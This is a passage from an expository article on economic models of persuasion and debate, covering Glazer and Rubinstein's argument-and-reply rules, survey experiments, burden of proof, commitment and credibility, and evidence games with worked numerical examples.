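Lipman (1999), in *Comments on Rubinstein's Economics and Language*, describes the general idea behind the debate model. A statement conveys what its evidence proves and also that the actual situation is one in which people would make that statement. The best language then conveys the most within some limit, which in the debate model is that the listener can process only two pieces of evidence.

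Lipman also points out, as a drawback of this approach, that meanings need not have any structure. Under the theory, "I live in Wisconsin and it is cold" could mean that the speaker is hungry or that Rubinstein lives in Israel, as long as everyone used it that way. The best argument-and-reply table has the same defect. Nothing about reports 2 and 4 explains why report 2 answers report 4 but report 4 does not answer report 2, so a debater could learn this only by memorising the table.

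### Which replies people choose

Glazer and Rubinstein put the question about capitals to students at Tel Aviv University. One group had to reply to Bangkok and another to Amsterdam. Rubinstein's book adds a third group, who chose a city to open with.

| City chosen | Opening argument (24 students) | Reply to Bangkok (38 students) | Reply to Amsterdam (62 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manila | 21% | 50% | 3% |
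| Brussels | 33% | 21% | 78% |
| Mexico City | 21% | 19% | 15% |
| Cairo | 25% | 11% | 5% |

The third group is too small to show that the students considered the four cities equally good arguments, and Brussels had a slight lead even in that group. But Manila's general appeal can't explain a drop in its share as large as 50 to 3 per cent, so the students were clearly responding to the city they had to answer.

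They may also have believed that education tends to rise or fall across a whole region. Manila would then be a good reply to Bangkok simply because a rise there suggests that Bangkok is an exception. Glazer and Rubinstein tried to rule out this explanation with a question about two television channels. An expert has written a report for each weekday, saying which channel has the better programmes that day. The opponent quotes Tuesday's report, and the debater can answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's, both of which favour his channel. About 69 per cent of 58 students chose Wednesday. Rubinstein remarks that Thursday is the last weekday in Israel, so one might have expected it to count for more.

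In another scenario from the expository chapter, two friends disagree about a band while a third, Alice, listens. One of them praises the musician on the far left. About 66 per cent of the students thought it more persuasive to reply that the second musician from the left was terrible than to reply that the fourth was. The order of the two options on the page made no difference. Glazer and Rubinstein don't report how many students answered.

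These surveys are fairly good evidence that the argument under attack affects which reply people prefer, but much weaker evidence for the proposed reason. The students had nothing to gain from a good answer, and they were predicting what would persuade someone else, so their answers don't show what a real listener would have believed. Nobody asked them what they would conclude about Manila if a debater skipped it. Someone may have chosen Wednesday only because they felt a reply should stay close to the subject. Glazer and Rubinstein themselves say the matter needs more experiments.

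They later repeated the capitals question on a larger scale. In *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps*, a chapter of his book *Economic Fables*, Rubinstein reports a survey of about 600 students. To answer Bangkok, 51 per cent chose Manila, 23 per cent Mexico City, and 13 per cent each Cairo and Brussels. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 71 per cent chose Brussels. These results are close to the earlier ones, so those were probably not due to small samples. But the question, its possible ambiguities and the researchers were largely the same. Rubinstein also warns readers that he has an interest in persuading them, and asks how they would know if he had left out experiments that failed.

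The same chapter describes a question that tests the inference more directly. A player draws one card from each of two packs of cards numbered 1 to 100. He wins a prize if he persuades the respondent that his two cards add up to more than 100. He may show only one of them, and he shows a 59.

A respondent who doesn't consider why the player showed this card reasons that the other card needs to be at least 42 for the sum to exceed 100. The probability of that is 59 per cent, so she guesses that the sum is above 100. A more suspicious respondent reasons that the player would have shown his higher card, so the other is at most 59. Only 18 of those 59 values bring the sum above 100, so she guesses that it isn't. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 57 per cent guessed that the sum was not above 100, and the rest (43 per cent) guessed that it was.

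Glazer and Rubinstein changed the story to a telephone call between two people with a shared interest. The call was cut off after the speaker had named the first card, and the great majority guessed that the sum was above 100. This comparison shows that many people take a speaker's motives into account. A large minority apparently don't, and a rule that relies on the listener's suspicion would mislead them.

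Another question tested the best rule for a single speaker, under which the listener accepts two aspects only if they come from the same group. In it, an exam has five questions, three on one page and two on the other, and an examinee may choose two to answer to show that he could answer at least three. By that rule, two correct answers from the page with three questions should be more convincing than one from each page. Of 1,300 respondents, 28 per cent agreed, 19 per cent thought the opposite, and more than half saw no difference. Rubinstein admits that most of the answers don't support the prediction. People may learn to draw such inferences in familiar kinds of argument without being able to work out the best rule for a new one.

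An independent experiment supports the general inference from missing evidence. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) studied why a weak argument for a conclusion can make people believe it less. In their game, two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wants the judge to decide that the sticks' average length is above five inches, and the other wants her to decide that it is below. Each may show her one stick. The researchers preregistered their design and analysed answers from 723 paid participants recruited online.

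The participants first saw an example set of sticks and said which one they expected each contestant to show. They then acted as the judge. A six-inch stick weakly favoured a contestant who wanted a long average, and a four-inch stick weakly favoured one who wanted a short average. Showing this weak evidence backfired among the 485 people who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. Their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7, on a scale where 50 meant undecided. The average was 50.1 among the 238 people who did not expect the strongest evidence.

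The result fits Glazer and Rubinstein's reasoning, because the missing evidence influenced only people who expected the contestant to show it. But Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations rather than assigning them at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Their sticks also had an obvious order of strength, whereas in the debate about capitals no city is stronger evidence than another, and the audience has to treat nearness as if it set the order. A direct test would have to ask listeners what they believe about Manila after a debater has skipped it.

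### Rules that people can state in words

Because the optimal table is so hard to put into words, Glazer and Rubinstein expect real persuasion rules to use relations both sides already recognise. To see the drawback, suppose five different experts wrote the reports on the bridge, and a rule can refer to their professions, marriages, offices or seniority but not to their names.

With three engineers and two economists, if a reply must come from an expert of the same profession, debater 1 wins only when he has all three engineers or both economists. This rule makes seven mistakes. He wrongly wins when he has only the two economists, and he wrongly loses in the six states where he has two engineers and one economist. Requiring a reply from an expert of the other profession also leads to seven mistakes, because debater 1 wrongly loses in the same six states and when he has only the three engineers.

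The listener makes only four mistakes with a single speaker because, when the speaker has two engineers and one economist, he can show the two engineers and win. In the debate, the third engineer is enough to defeat him. The rule can't specify a particular engineer, so debater 2 can pick whichever one helps him. Three of the five openings therefore test the same set of three engineers, whereas the openings in the optimal table test five different sets.

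The expository chapter names two rules as optimal for the case of one economist and four engineers, but they don't do equally well. Under the first, debater 1 wins if he opens with an engineer and debater 2 doesn't answer with the economist, so debater 1 needs the economist and at least one engineer on his side. He wrongly wins in the four states where he has the economist and exactly one engineer, and wrongly loses in the five states where he has three or four engineers but not the economist, for a total of nine mistakes.

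Under the second rule, debater 1 wins if and only if he opens with the economist. This rule makes the same nine mistakes plus a tenth, because he also wrongly wins when the economist is the only expert on his side. Requiring a reply from the same profession makes nine mistakes. Debater 1 then wins whenever he has the economist, because there is no other economist to answer with, and also when he has all four engineers. He wrongly wins in five states and wrongly loses in the four where he has three engineers and no economist. A check of all sixteen possible rules shows that nine is the minimum. A single speaker again does better, since a listener who asks him for two engineers makes only six mistakes.

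Suppose that the five experts are two married couples and one single person. Under the expository chapter's first rule, if debater 1 opens with a married expert, he wins unless debater 2 answers with that expert's spouse. If he opens with the single expert, he loses to any married one. Debater 1 can therefore win exactly when both members of some couple support him. He wrongly wins in the two states where only a couple supports him, and wrongly loses in the four where his supporters are the single expert and one member of each couple, for a total of six mistakes.

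Glazer and Rubinstein also give a rule that requires a reply from the other couple. It too makes six mistakes, which they state is the minimum. Combining that reply with a privilege for the single expert reduces the number to five. Under the combined rule, debater 1 wins if he opens with the single expert, whatever the reply. If he opens with a married expert, debater 2 wins only by answering with a member of the other couple. When debater 1 has three married experts, he has one whole couple, so he opens with his one expert from the other couple, and debater 2 has no member of the whole couple to reply with. Debater 1 therefore wins in every state where he should. He wrongly wins only in the five states where he has the single expert and at most one other.

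If the experts have offices 1 to 5 along a corridor, the best rule requires debater 2 to answer with a neighbour of the expert debater 1 cited. Because the experts at the ends have only one neighbour, debater 1 can win by opening with expert 1 if expert 2 also supports him, or with expert 5 if expert 4 does. He therefore wrongly wins when his only supporters are 1 and 2, or 4 and 5. He wrongly loses when his supporters are 1, 3 and 4, or 1, 3 and 5, or 2, 3 and 5, because each of them has a neighbour who supports debater 2. The rule makes five mistakes, as many as one that requires a single speaker to show two neighbouring experts who support him.

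**Seniority.** Lipman notes that orderings are common in ordinary language, but an ordering does badly here. If debater 2 must answer with someone more senior, debater 1 wins whenever the most senior expert is on his side. Otherwise, debater 2 can always answer with that expert. The listener may as well read only the most senior expert's report, and makes five mistakes in each direction, ten in all. A rule that requires a more junior expert does no better.

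The following table compares the number of mistakes in the 32 states under these rules with the fewest a listener could make with two arguments from a single speaker.

| What the rule can mention | Reply rule in the expository chapter | Best reply rule | Best rule for one speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession, three and two | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Profession, one and four | 9 or 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Marriage | 6 | 5 | 6 |
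| Neighbouring offices | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Seniority | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A reply helps only in the marriage example, where it prevents one mistake. Five examples can't show how often a reply would help with other categories, but they make it doubtful that ordinary debates benefit much from the optimal table's advantage.

These examples also bear on the survey results. In the corridor, nearness is a good guide to replies, because requiring a reply from a non-neighbour would lead to seven mistakes instead of five. With three engineers and two economists, a reply from the same profession works no better than one from the other profession. In the marriage example, the best rule asks for a reply from the other couple. The model can therefore justify judging a reply by the argument it answers, but not a general preference for the nearest reply. If people do prefer Manila because of what a more distant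 city would concede, a more likely explanation is that "the nearest city" is easy for both the debater and the audience to recognise.

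## Listing claims, conceding points and refuting the other side

Rules that people can state in words did badly in the last examples partly because each debater could only show aspects in his own favour. If debater 1 may also make claims without proving them, a two-sentence rule avoids every mistake. Debater 1 names three of the five reports and says all three support the bridge. He loses if debater 2 shows that one of them opposes it, and otherwise he wins.

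Glazer and Rubinstein describe this procedure in a short comment on their main model, along with another in which debater 1 may concede an aspect. Neither leads to any mistakes, whereas even the best versions of the three basic procedures, in which debaters can only make arguments, lead to between three and five. In this example, the listener avoids more mistakes by allowing a new kind of move than by choosing the best order.

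### Three claims and one refutation

In state (1,1,2,2,1), debater 1 names aspects 1, 2 and 5. Debater 2 holds only 3 and 4, so he can't disprove anything on the list, and debater 1 rightly wins. In (1,2,2,2,1), debater 1 holds only 1 and 5, so any list of three includes at least one false claim. If he names 1, 2 and 5, debater 2 shows aspect 2 and wins. The same reasoning applies to all 32 states, because debater 1 can make three true claims exactly when he holds a majority.

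The list alone proves nothing, since debater 1 could recite it in any state. It becomes informative because debater 2 will disprove it if he can. When he doesn't, the listener can conclude that all three claims are true, although she has seen no proof of any of them.

The list also removes the shortage of openings that caused the earlier mistakes, because each of the ten bare majorities has its own list. The procedure therefore works for any odd number of aspects. With 21, debater 1 names eleven, and debater 2 still needs to disprove only one. This saves the listener time on proof but not on talk, because she has to hear all eleven claims.

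Much of the benefit comes from debater 2 knowing which claim to attack. Without debater 2, a listener who read one of the three named reports at random would miss a single false claim two times out of three and make about 8.3 mistakes on average. Glazer and Rubinstein studied a similar problem in a later paper. A judge wants to release a suspect only if the testimonies of two witnesses substantially contradict each other, but she can investigate at most one of the witnesses. She hears only from the suspect's lawyer, with no opponent to tell her which witness to investigate.

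Order still matters in one respect, because the refutation has to come after the list. If debater 2 had to choose his evidence while debater 1 was choosing his claims, he would often disprove something debater 1 had not said, and the listener would make about 9.6 mistakes under the same persuasion rule.

### Conceding an aspect

Glazer and Rubinstein's other procedure forbids false statements but lets debater 1 show an aspect that goes against him. Arrange the five aspects in a circle, so that 1 follows 5. Debater 1 opens by showing one aspect, and the replies that defeat him depend on which side it favours:

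| Aspect debater 1 shows | If it favours him, debater 2 wins by showing | If it goes against him, debater 2 wins by showing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 5 |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1, 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2, 4 or 5 |
| 4 | 1 or 5 | 1, 3 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 4 |

After an argument, debater 2 can win with either of the next two aspects on the circle. After a concession, he can also win with the aspect just before the one conceded. The extra reply is necessary because debater 1 can't count the conceded aspect towards his majority and so needs three others.

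In the state (1,1,1,2,2), the aspects favouring debater 1 are consecutive. He shows aspect 1, and debater 2 would need aspect 2 or 3 to defeat him. Both favour debater 1, so he wins.

In (1,1,2,1,2), debater 1 holds aspects 1, 2 and 4, which are not consecutive. None of them works as an argument, because debater 2 can answer aspect 1 or 2 with aspect 3, and aspect 4 with aspect 5. But debater 1 can win by conceding aspect 5, which he could not have won anyway. Debater 2 would then need to show aspect 1, 2 or 4, and he holds none of them.

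Conceding a point doesn't help debater 1 when he should lose. In (1,2,1,2,2), where he holds only aspects 1 and 3, his best hope is to concede aspect 2, because he holds both its neighbours. Debater 2 defeats him by showing aspect 4. Every opening wins only if debater 1 holds three particular aspects, which he can't do with a minority. The five arguments cover the five bare majorities whose aspects are consecutive, and the five concessions cover the other five. If he holds four or five aspects, at least three are consecutive, so he can win with an argument.

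This procedure uses the same amount of evidence as an argument and a reply, one aspect from each side. Debater 1 doesn't need to prove that a conceded aspect goes against him, because if he falsely concedes an aspect that he holds, he still wins only if he holds three others. He does have to prove an aspect that he claims for himself, since debater 2's winning replies don't include that aspect.

The concession table is easier to remember than the best table for arguments, but people would still have to agree on the arbitrary circle. The list of three claims doesn't require this agreement. Glazer and Rubinstein leave both procedures out of their main analysis because they want to study how arguments relate to counterarguments.

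### What the refuter must know, have and want

Both procedures require a debater 2 who knows the facts, can disprove any false claim that matters, and wants to do so. The last condition is the safest to assume in a yes-or-no debate, because debater 2 wins the decision if his refutation succeeds. But if the two sides have secretly settled, or if both want the bridge, debater 1 can list any three reports and win in all 32 states, including the 16 in which he should lose.

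Missing proof increases the number of mistakes more gradually. Suppose both debaters know all five facts, but debater 2 has only a 90 per cent chance of having the document for each aspect in his favour, independently of the others. If two aspects favour debater 1, he has to make one false claim, and he succeeds one time in ten. If only one does, he has to make two, and he succeeds one time in a hundred. The list of three leads to an expected total of about 1.05 mistakes over the 32 states. If the chance of having each document is only 50 per cent, the expected total is 6.4.

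The best argument-and-reply rule also does worse when proof is missing. Even if debater 1 can prove everything in his favour, the rule leads to about 3.9 mistakes when debater 2 has a 90 per cent chance of having each document, and 8.3 when the chance is 50 per cent.

The figures for the list assume that debater 1 doesn't know which documents are missing. If he knows, he can choose false claims that debater 2 can't disprove. With the 90 per cent chance, the average then rises from 1.05 to about 3.0, which removes most of the list's advantage.

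### Believing a claim until someone refutes it

The list works for a decision with two outcomes. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, ask when a listener can learn the whole truth from several informed speakers who speak in turn and can prove only some of what they say. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for *robust inference rules*, which lead her to the truth even if she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. She needs surprisingly little proof if she knows that their preferences conflict, because someone will want to correct any mistaken inference.

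As Glazer and Rubinstein describe the model, the listener believes one party's claim unless the other party refutes it. This works only if, whenever the claim is false, the party who would gain from correcting it can show something that he could not show if the claim were true. He does not need to be able to prove what is true instead.

Suppose a bridge could be built at a northern, central or southern site, and only one of them has solid ground. Two geologists, A and B, know which one. They rank the sites in opposite orders because they own different pieces of land nearby, but the listener doesn't know either ranking. A geologist can prove a site is bad by drilling a sample there, but no sample can prove a site is good. The listener has time to look at only one sample.

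She asks A to name a site. If B can't show a bad sample from it, she builds there. If he can, she builds at whichever other site he names, without asking for more proof.

Suppose the central site is the good one. A ranks the sites south, centre, north, and B ranks them in the opposite order. If A names the southern site, B drills there and then names the northern one, which A likes least. So A does better to name the central site, and B can't refute him.

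The same happens whenever A and B have opposite rankings. A can always secure the good site by naming it, since no sample will count against it. B can secure it too, because if A names a bad site, B can refute him and name the good one. Neither will accept a site he likes less than the good one, and because their rankings are opposite, one of them likes every other site less. The listener therefore builds on the good site without learning either one's ranking.

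One refutation is enough here only if A thinks ahead. If he carelessly names the southern site in the example, B wins the northern one with an unchecked claim. With time for another sample, A could refute B in turn, which would leave only the central site. This danger doesn't arise in a yes-or-no decision, because rejecting one outcome leaves only the other.

Who speaks first can also matter. Suppose A can drill anywhere but B has no access to the southern site. If A speaks first and prefers the south, he can name it falsely and B can't refute him. If B speaks first, A can check whatever B names. The listener should therefore let the geologist who is better able to refute speak second.

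She still has to know that the rankings conflict. If both geologists preferred the southern site, A would name it and B would not dispute the claim. If neither could prove anything, B could deny true and false claims alike, so his denial would not by itself show that A was wrong.

### Silence and the burden of proof

Silence is harder to interpret in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) than in the debates described so far, where a debater who stayed silent had nothing useful to say. An arbitrator must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff, relying on the evidence the two parties submit. She can verify each submission but not how much either party knows, so she can't simply assume the worst when one of them submits nothing.

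Suppose that a speaker has evidence half of the time. The evidence is equally likely to put the chance that his side is right at 80 per cent or at 20 per cent, and he shows it only if it is favourable. The listener initially puts the chance at 50 per cent, and should lower it to 40 if he stays silent. If he were 90 per cent likely to have evidence, she should lower it to about 25, because his silence would more probably mean that he was hiding unfavourable evidence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives a general version of this result, in which silence never looks better, and usually looks worse, when a speaker is more likely to be informed.

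In Shin's model, each party may learn whether the correct compensation is above or below various amounts. Glazer and Rubinstein describe one equilibrium in which the plaintiff reports only findings that the correct amount is above some level, and the defendant only findings that it is below some level. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* calls this kind of selective disclosure "sanitization strategies", a term it takes from Shin. Shin finds that the arbitrator can follow a fairly simple rule, which shows how her decision should change as the parties become better or worse informed.

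Limited time does little harm in that equilibrium. If the plaintiff proves he is owed at least 70,000 dollars, also proving he is owed at least 50,000 adds nothing. One finding from each side is therefore enough, as long as it is that side's strongest.

The *burden of proof* decides who loses if neither side shows anything. It should usually fall on the better-informed side. Suppose a single disputed fact is equally likely to favour either party, and the plaintiff is better informed: he has proof 90 per cent of the time when the fact favours him, while the defendant has proof only 50 per cent of the time when it favours the defendant. If neither side offers proof, the chance that the fact favours the plaintiff is only one in six, because he would probably have had proof if it did.

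If the plaintiff bears the burden, the listener errs only when the fact favours him and he has no proof, which happens 5 per cent of the time. If the defendant bears it, she errs 25 per cent of the time. She also needs to hear only the side that bears the burden. When that is the plaintiff, he wins if he has proof and loses otherwise, so the defendant's evidence can't change the outcome. This calculation treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, so it doesn't settle who should bear the burden in a criminal trial.

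Listing three claims also puts the burden of proof on the refuter, who loses if he can show nothing. The better-documented debater should therefore do the refuting. If debater 1 has a 90 per cent chance of holding each document in his favour and debater 2 has a 50 per cent chance, the listener makes 6.4 mistakes on average when debater 1 lists and debater 2 refutes. Reversing the roles reduces this to 1.05. Going first doesn't disadvantage the debater with less proof, because he has to know the facts but doesn't have to prove them.

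### Whether two opposed parties beat one investigator

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compares an arbitrator who hears the two parties with one who investigates for herself. He finds that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof effectively. In a 1996 working paper of the same title, Shin explains the advantage in terms of increasing returns, since each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of an investigating arbitrator's information.

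The single disputed fact illustrates this roughly. The parties have proof 90 and 50 per cent of the time when the fact favours them, an average of 70. An arbitrator who found the truth by herself 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise guessed, would err in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent if she heard the parties. The example also shows the increasing returns. If the plaintiff has proof 70 per cent of the time, raising the defendant's rate from 50 to 70 per cent doesn't reduce errors, because the plaintiff can already bear the burden of proof equally well. Raising it from 70 to 90 per cent cuts errors from 15 per cent to 5. But when the parties are equally informed, hearing them is no more accurate than investigating in this example, so the example leaves out part of what makes Shin's result strict.

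In other models, hearing opposed parties is not always best for the listener. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2011), in *Strategic Information Revelation when Experts Compete to Influence*, found that a listener can do worse when one expert becomes more likely to be informed. She may even do best with two experts who share an extreme agenda.

Kartik and colleagues study costly disclosure. They assume that the speakers have separate pieces of evidence and that each speaker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the listener's belief. When disclosure is free, adding a second speaker doesn't change what the first discloses. When it is costly, a second speaker can lead the first to disclose less, even if their interests are opposed, and the listener may end up worse off than with one speaker.

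Suppose a speaker has evidence that his side has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and the listener would put the chance at 40 per cent if he kept silent. Disclosing the evidence gains him ten points, so he will do it even if the effort is as bad for him as losing eight points. Now add a second source that reveals the truth half of the time and otherwise tells the listener nothing. If the speaker keeps silent, he expects her belief to average 45 per cent, because it will average 50 when the source reveals the truth and stay at 40 when it doesn't. Disclosure now gains him only five points, so he keeps silent.

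Kartik and colleagues present this as a qualification of Shin's argument for adversarial procedures, since litigation and arbitration are expensive. The qualification applies less to a debater who can refute a list of three claims. One disclosure wins him the whole decision, so a cost will deter him only if it exceeds what the decision is worth to him. If it does, debater 1 can make false claims without fear of refutation.

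## Whether the listener gains by fixing the decision rule in advance

All the persuasion rules so far require commitment, meaning that the listener must keep to the rule she announced. Real listeners may find this difficult, since a judge can change her mind after both sides have spoken. If the debaters expect her to, they may choose different arguments, and the rule may stop working.

The danger disappears if the rule is *credible*, meaning that the listener would follow it even if she were free not to. To check whether it is credible, game theorists treat her as another player, who hears the arguments and then decides freely. They look for a *sequential equilibrium*, in which every player makes the best available choice at every point, given beliefs that fit the other players' plans.

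### The best debate rule without a promise

Glazer and Rubinstein checked their rule for one argument and one reply, which makes three mistakes in the 32 states. They assume debater 1 opens with his lowest-numbered argument that debater 2 can't defeat, or with his lowest-numbered argument if debater 2 can defeat them all. They assume debater 2 replies with his lowest-numbered winning argument, or with his lowest-numbered argument if none wins.

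Suppose debater 1 opens with aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 3. Under the rule, only a reply with aspect 2 would defeat that opening, so the listener infers that aspect 2 favours debater 1. She knows nothing about aspects 4 and 5. Debater 1 has a majority unless both favour debater 2, so the chance that he deserves to win is 0.75. She would therefore decide for him even if the rule did not require it.

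If debater 2 replies with aspect 2 instead, the listener infers that debater 1 had no winning opening, because he would have used it. He can't hold both 3 and 4, or he would have opened with 3. He can't hold both 4 and 5 either, or he would have opened with 5, since only 1 and 4 defeat it and he would hold both. That leaves five states, in which he holds aspect 1 alone, or with 3, or with 4, or with 5, or with both 3 and 5. He has a majority only in the last, so the chance that he deserves to win is 0.2, and the listener decides against him as the rule requires.

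If one works through all 32 states in this way, 14 different exchanges can occur. The listener remains uncertain after only three of them:

| Exchange | States that lead to it | States in which debater 1 deserves to win | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answered by 2 | 5 | 1 | O2 |
| 1 answered by 3 | 4 | 3 | O1 |
| 3 answered by 1 | 3 | 2 | O1 |

Each of these exchanges contains one of the rule's three mistakes. The listener can't avoid these mistakes by changing her mind, because she can't tell the state in which the rule is wrong from the more numerous states in which it is right.

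Some exchanges, such as 3 answered by 5, never happen if both debaters follow their plans. If one happens anyway, the theory leaves the listener some freedom in what to believe. Glazer and Rubinstein assume she then believes that aspects 1, 2 and 3 all favour debater 1, which again supports the rule.

### Another equilibrium, with seven mistakes

The same debate has other equilibria, and Glazer and Rubinstein call one particularly natural. Debater 1 opens with the first aspect in his favour. Debater 2 replies with the next aspect after it that favours him or, if there is none, with the first aspect that does. The listener assumes they do this, so she credits debater 2 with every aspect before the opening and debater 1 with every aspect between the opening and a reply that is later in the order. She then decides for whoever is ahead, or for debater 1 if they are tied.

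In (1,1,2,2,2), debater 1 opens with aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 3. The listener correctly infers that aspect 2 favours debater 1, so she counts two aspects to one and wrongly decides for debater 1.

Debater 1 wins whenever he holds aspect 1, because the reply can at best tie the count and he wins ties. This is a mistake in the five states where he holds aspect 1 and at most one other. He also wrongly wins when he holds only 2 and 3, since the count is then tied at two each. He wrongly loses when he holds 2, 4 and 5, because he opens with 2, debater 2 replies with 3, and the listener already credits debater 2 with aspect 1.

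Neither debater can do better by changing his plan. If debater 1 skipped an aspect that he held, for example, the listener would credit it to his opponent. Given what she infers, the listener never chooses the less likely side. The three could therefore keep making seven mistakes, an error rate of 22 per cent instead of 9.

In this example, commitment settles which equilibrium the listener and the debaters play. It doesn't give her a better rule, since the rule with three mistakes is already credible. A non-binding announcement might achieve the same, because she has no reason to break the rule if the debaters believe her. But if they expect her to listen in the other way, they will argue accordingly, and her best response will be to listen that way.

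### One speaker and a yes-or-no decision

In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), Glazer and Rubinstein considered a single speaker who wants the listener to say yes in every state, while she wants to say yes only in some. The statements he can make depend on the state, so each one proves that the state is one in which he could make it. They proved that if the number of states is finite, every rule that minimises the listener's chance of error is credible. This holds even if some errors are worse for her than others. They had found the same property in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), where the listener can check only one of two facts.

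Their example shows why the result is not obvious. A television producer wants a guest with strong political views, whether hawk or dove. Of the candidates, 20 per cent are hawks, 20 per cent are doves, 30 per cent are pretenders who can talk like either, and 30 per cent are ignorant and can say nothing useful. The best rule is to invite anyone who talks like a hawk or a dove. The producer then makes a mistake only with the pretenders, 30 per cent of the time.

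If all the pretenders talk like doves, there are 30 pretenders for every 20 sincere candidates in that group, and the producer would rather turn the whole group away. But a pretender gets invited whichever view he professes, so he has no reason to prefer either. If half of the pretenders talk like hawks instead, each side has 20 sincere candidates for every 15 pretenders, and the producer is happy to keep to the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein call the equal split a knife-edge condition, but in this example the producer will keep to the rule as long as between one-third and two-thirds of the pretenders talk like hawks.

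The general proof moves undeserving speakers in the same way. Suppose that more undeserving than deserving speakers make some accepted statement. Any undeserving speaker who can make another accepted statement, where deserving speakers are in the majority, can switch to it and still be accepted. If these moves can't remove the excess, the undeserving speakers must be confined to a group of accepted statements in which they outnumber the deserving ones. If the listener rejected the whole group, she would turn away more undeserving speakers than deserving ones and make fewer mistakes, so her rule can't have been optimal. A similar argument covers the statements she rejects.

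With one speaker and a yes-or-no decision, the listener also gains nothing from deciding by lottery. Suppose a rule accepts some statements with a probability of one-half. She does at least as well by raising that probability to the next level she uses if the speakers who choose those statements are mostly deserving, or by rejecting the statements outright if the speakers are mostly undeserving. She can repeat this until no lotteries are left. But Heckett and Conitzer showed that lotteries can reduce her mistakes when two debaters speak at once.

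The best one-speaker rule for five aspects, which requires two aspects from {1,2,3} or from {4,5}, passes the test easily. If the speaker shows aspects 1 and 2, he may hold only those two, in which case he shouldn't win. But he would also have to show them if he held 1, 2 and 4, or 1, 2 and 5. So he is at least twice as likely to deserve the win as not, however he chooses when he has several acceptable pairs.

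### More than two possible decisions

Glazer and Rubinstein show that the result can fail when the listener has three decisions to choose from. In a version of their example about grants, a funder can give a full grant, a half grant or nothing. Forty per cent of projects are strong and deserve a full grant, and the rest are middling and deserve half. A middling applicant has a report that proves his project is middling, but he may withhold it. A strong applicant has no evidence to show. The funder gains one point for the right grant, loses one for a grant of the wrong size, and gets zero if she gives nothing.

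If she can commit to a rule in advance, she gives half grants to applicants who show the report and nothing to those who don't. Middling applicants then show it, and she averages 0.6 points. Without commitment, this rule isn't credible, because once an applicant has shown nothing, she knows his project is strong and would rather give him a full grant. If middling applicants expected that, they would hide their reports too. She then averages only 0.2 points in any equilibrium, the same as if she gave everyone half a grant.

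Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, found that the critical condition for the result is that the listener's payoff be a concave function of the speaker's. As the speaker's payoff rises, each further increase must add no more to the listener's payoff than an equal earlier increase did. The listener's payoff may rise and then fall, but it can't fall and then rise. Glazer and Rubinstein had suspected that the result depended instead on there being only two decisions.

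Under Sher's condition, neither commitment nor lotteries help the listener, however many decisions she can choose from. A yes-or-no decision always satisfies the condition, because there is only one step, from no to yes. The funder's payoff violates it because, for a strong project, she gets zero for refusing, minus one for a half grant and one for a full grant.

### Rewards, evidence and the whole truth

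Many decisions involve choosing an amount rather than one of two or three outcomes, as when an employer sets a salary or investors set a share price. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) studies a speaker who chooses which hard evidence to show a listener, who then sets the speaker's reward. It compares a listener who commits to a reward policy in advance with one who decides after seeing the evidence, and finds conditions under which the outcome is the same.

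The speaker must want as high a reward as possible, whatever his evidence. He must be able to show all his evidence, though he may also hide some and pass for someone who has less. The listener's payoff must be *single-peaked*, meaning that for any belief she might hold, one reward is best and she does worse the further she moves from it in either direction. This condition is weaker than concavity, because her losses may level off far from the peak.

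Hart and colleagues illustrate the result with an example in their 2015 version. A dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, and her loss is the square of the difference between his salary and his value. With probability 1/2 he has no evidence, and his expected value is 60. With probability 1/4 he has good evidence and is worth 90. With probability 1/4 he has bad evidence and is worth 30.

If the dean doesn't commit to a salary rule in advance, a professor with good evidence shows it and earns 90. One with bad evidence would earn 30 if he showed it, so he stays silent. When the dean hears nothing, she is twice as likely to be facing a professor without evidence as one with bad evidence. She then does best to pay the average of 60, 60 and 30, which is 50.

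If the dean commits to salaries in advance, she could try to get the professor to disclose bad evidence. But he will disclose it only if it earns him at least as much as silence, so she would have to pay a professor worth 30 at least as much as one worth 60. Suppose she promises 50 for bad evidence and 40 for silence. Every professor now discloses the evidence he has, but her average loss rises from 150 to 300 because each of those two salaries is 20 away from what the professor is worth. Whenever she pays more for bad evidence than for silence, she can reduce her loss by bringing the two salaries closer together. She does best by paying the same for both, and the best common salary is 50. Silence therefore earns 50 with or without commitment.

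The general proof builds on the same observation. Commitment could help only by persuading people to reveal evidence they would otherwise hide. They hide it to pass for someone more valuable, so to get them to reveal it, the listener would have to reward them at least as much as the more valuable person. With single-peaked payoffs, she does better to give both the same reward, and the best shared reward is the one she would choose without commitment, knowing that she couldn't tell them apart.

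### Giving the truth a slight advantage

The result doesn't cover every equilibrium, because some are as poor as the one with seven mistakes in the five-aspect debate. Hart and colleagues therefore consider *truth-leaning* equilibria, in which a speaker who can't gain by hiding evidence reveals all of it. If the listener sees evidence she didn't expect anyone to show, she assumes it is all the speaker has.

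They show why this is needed by splitting the professors with good evidence into two groups. Now 20% of all professors have only good evidence and are worth 102, while 5% have both good and bad evidence and are worth 42. Together the two groups still average 90. In one equilibrium, both groups show their good evidence and earn 90, and everyone else stays silent and earns 50.

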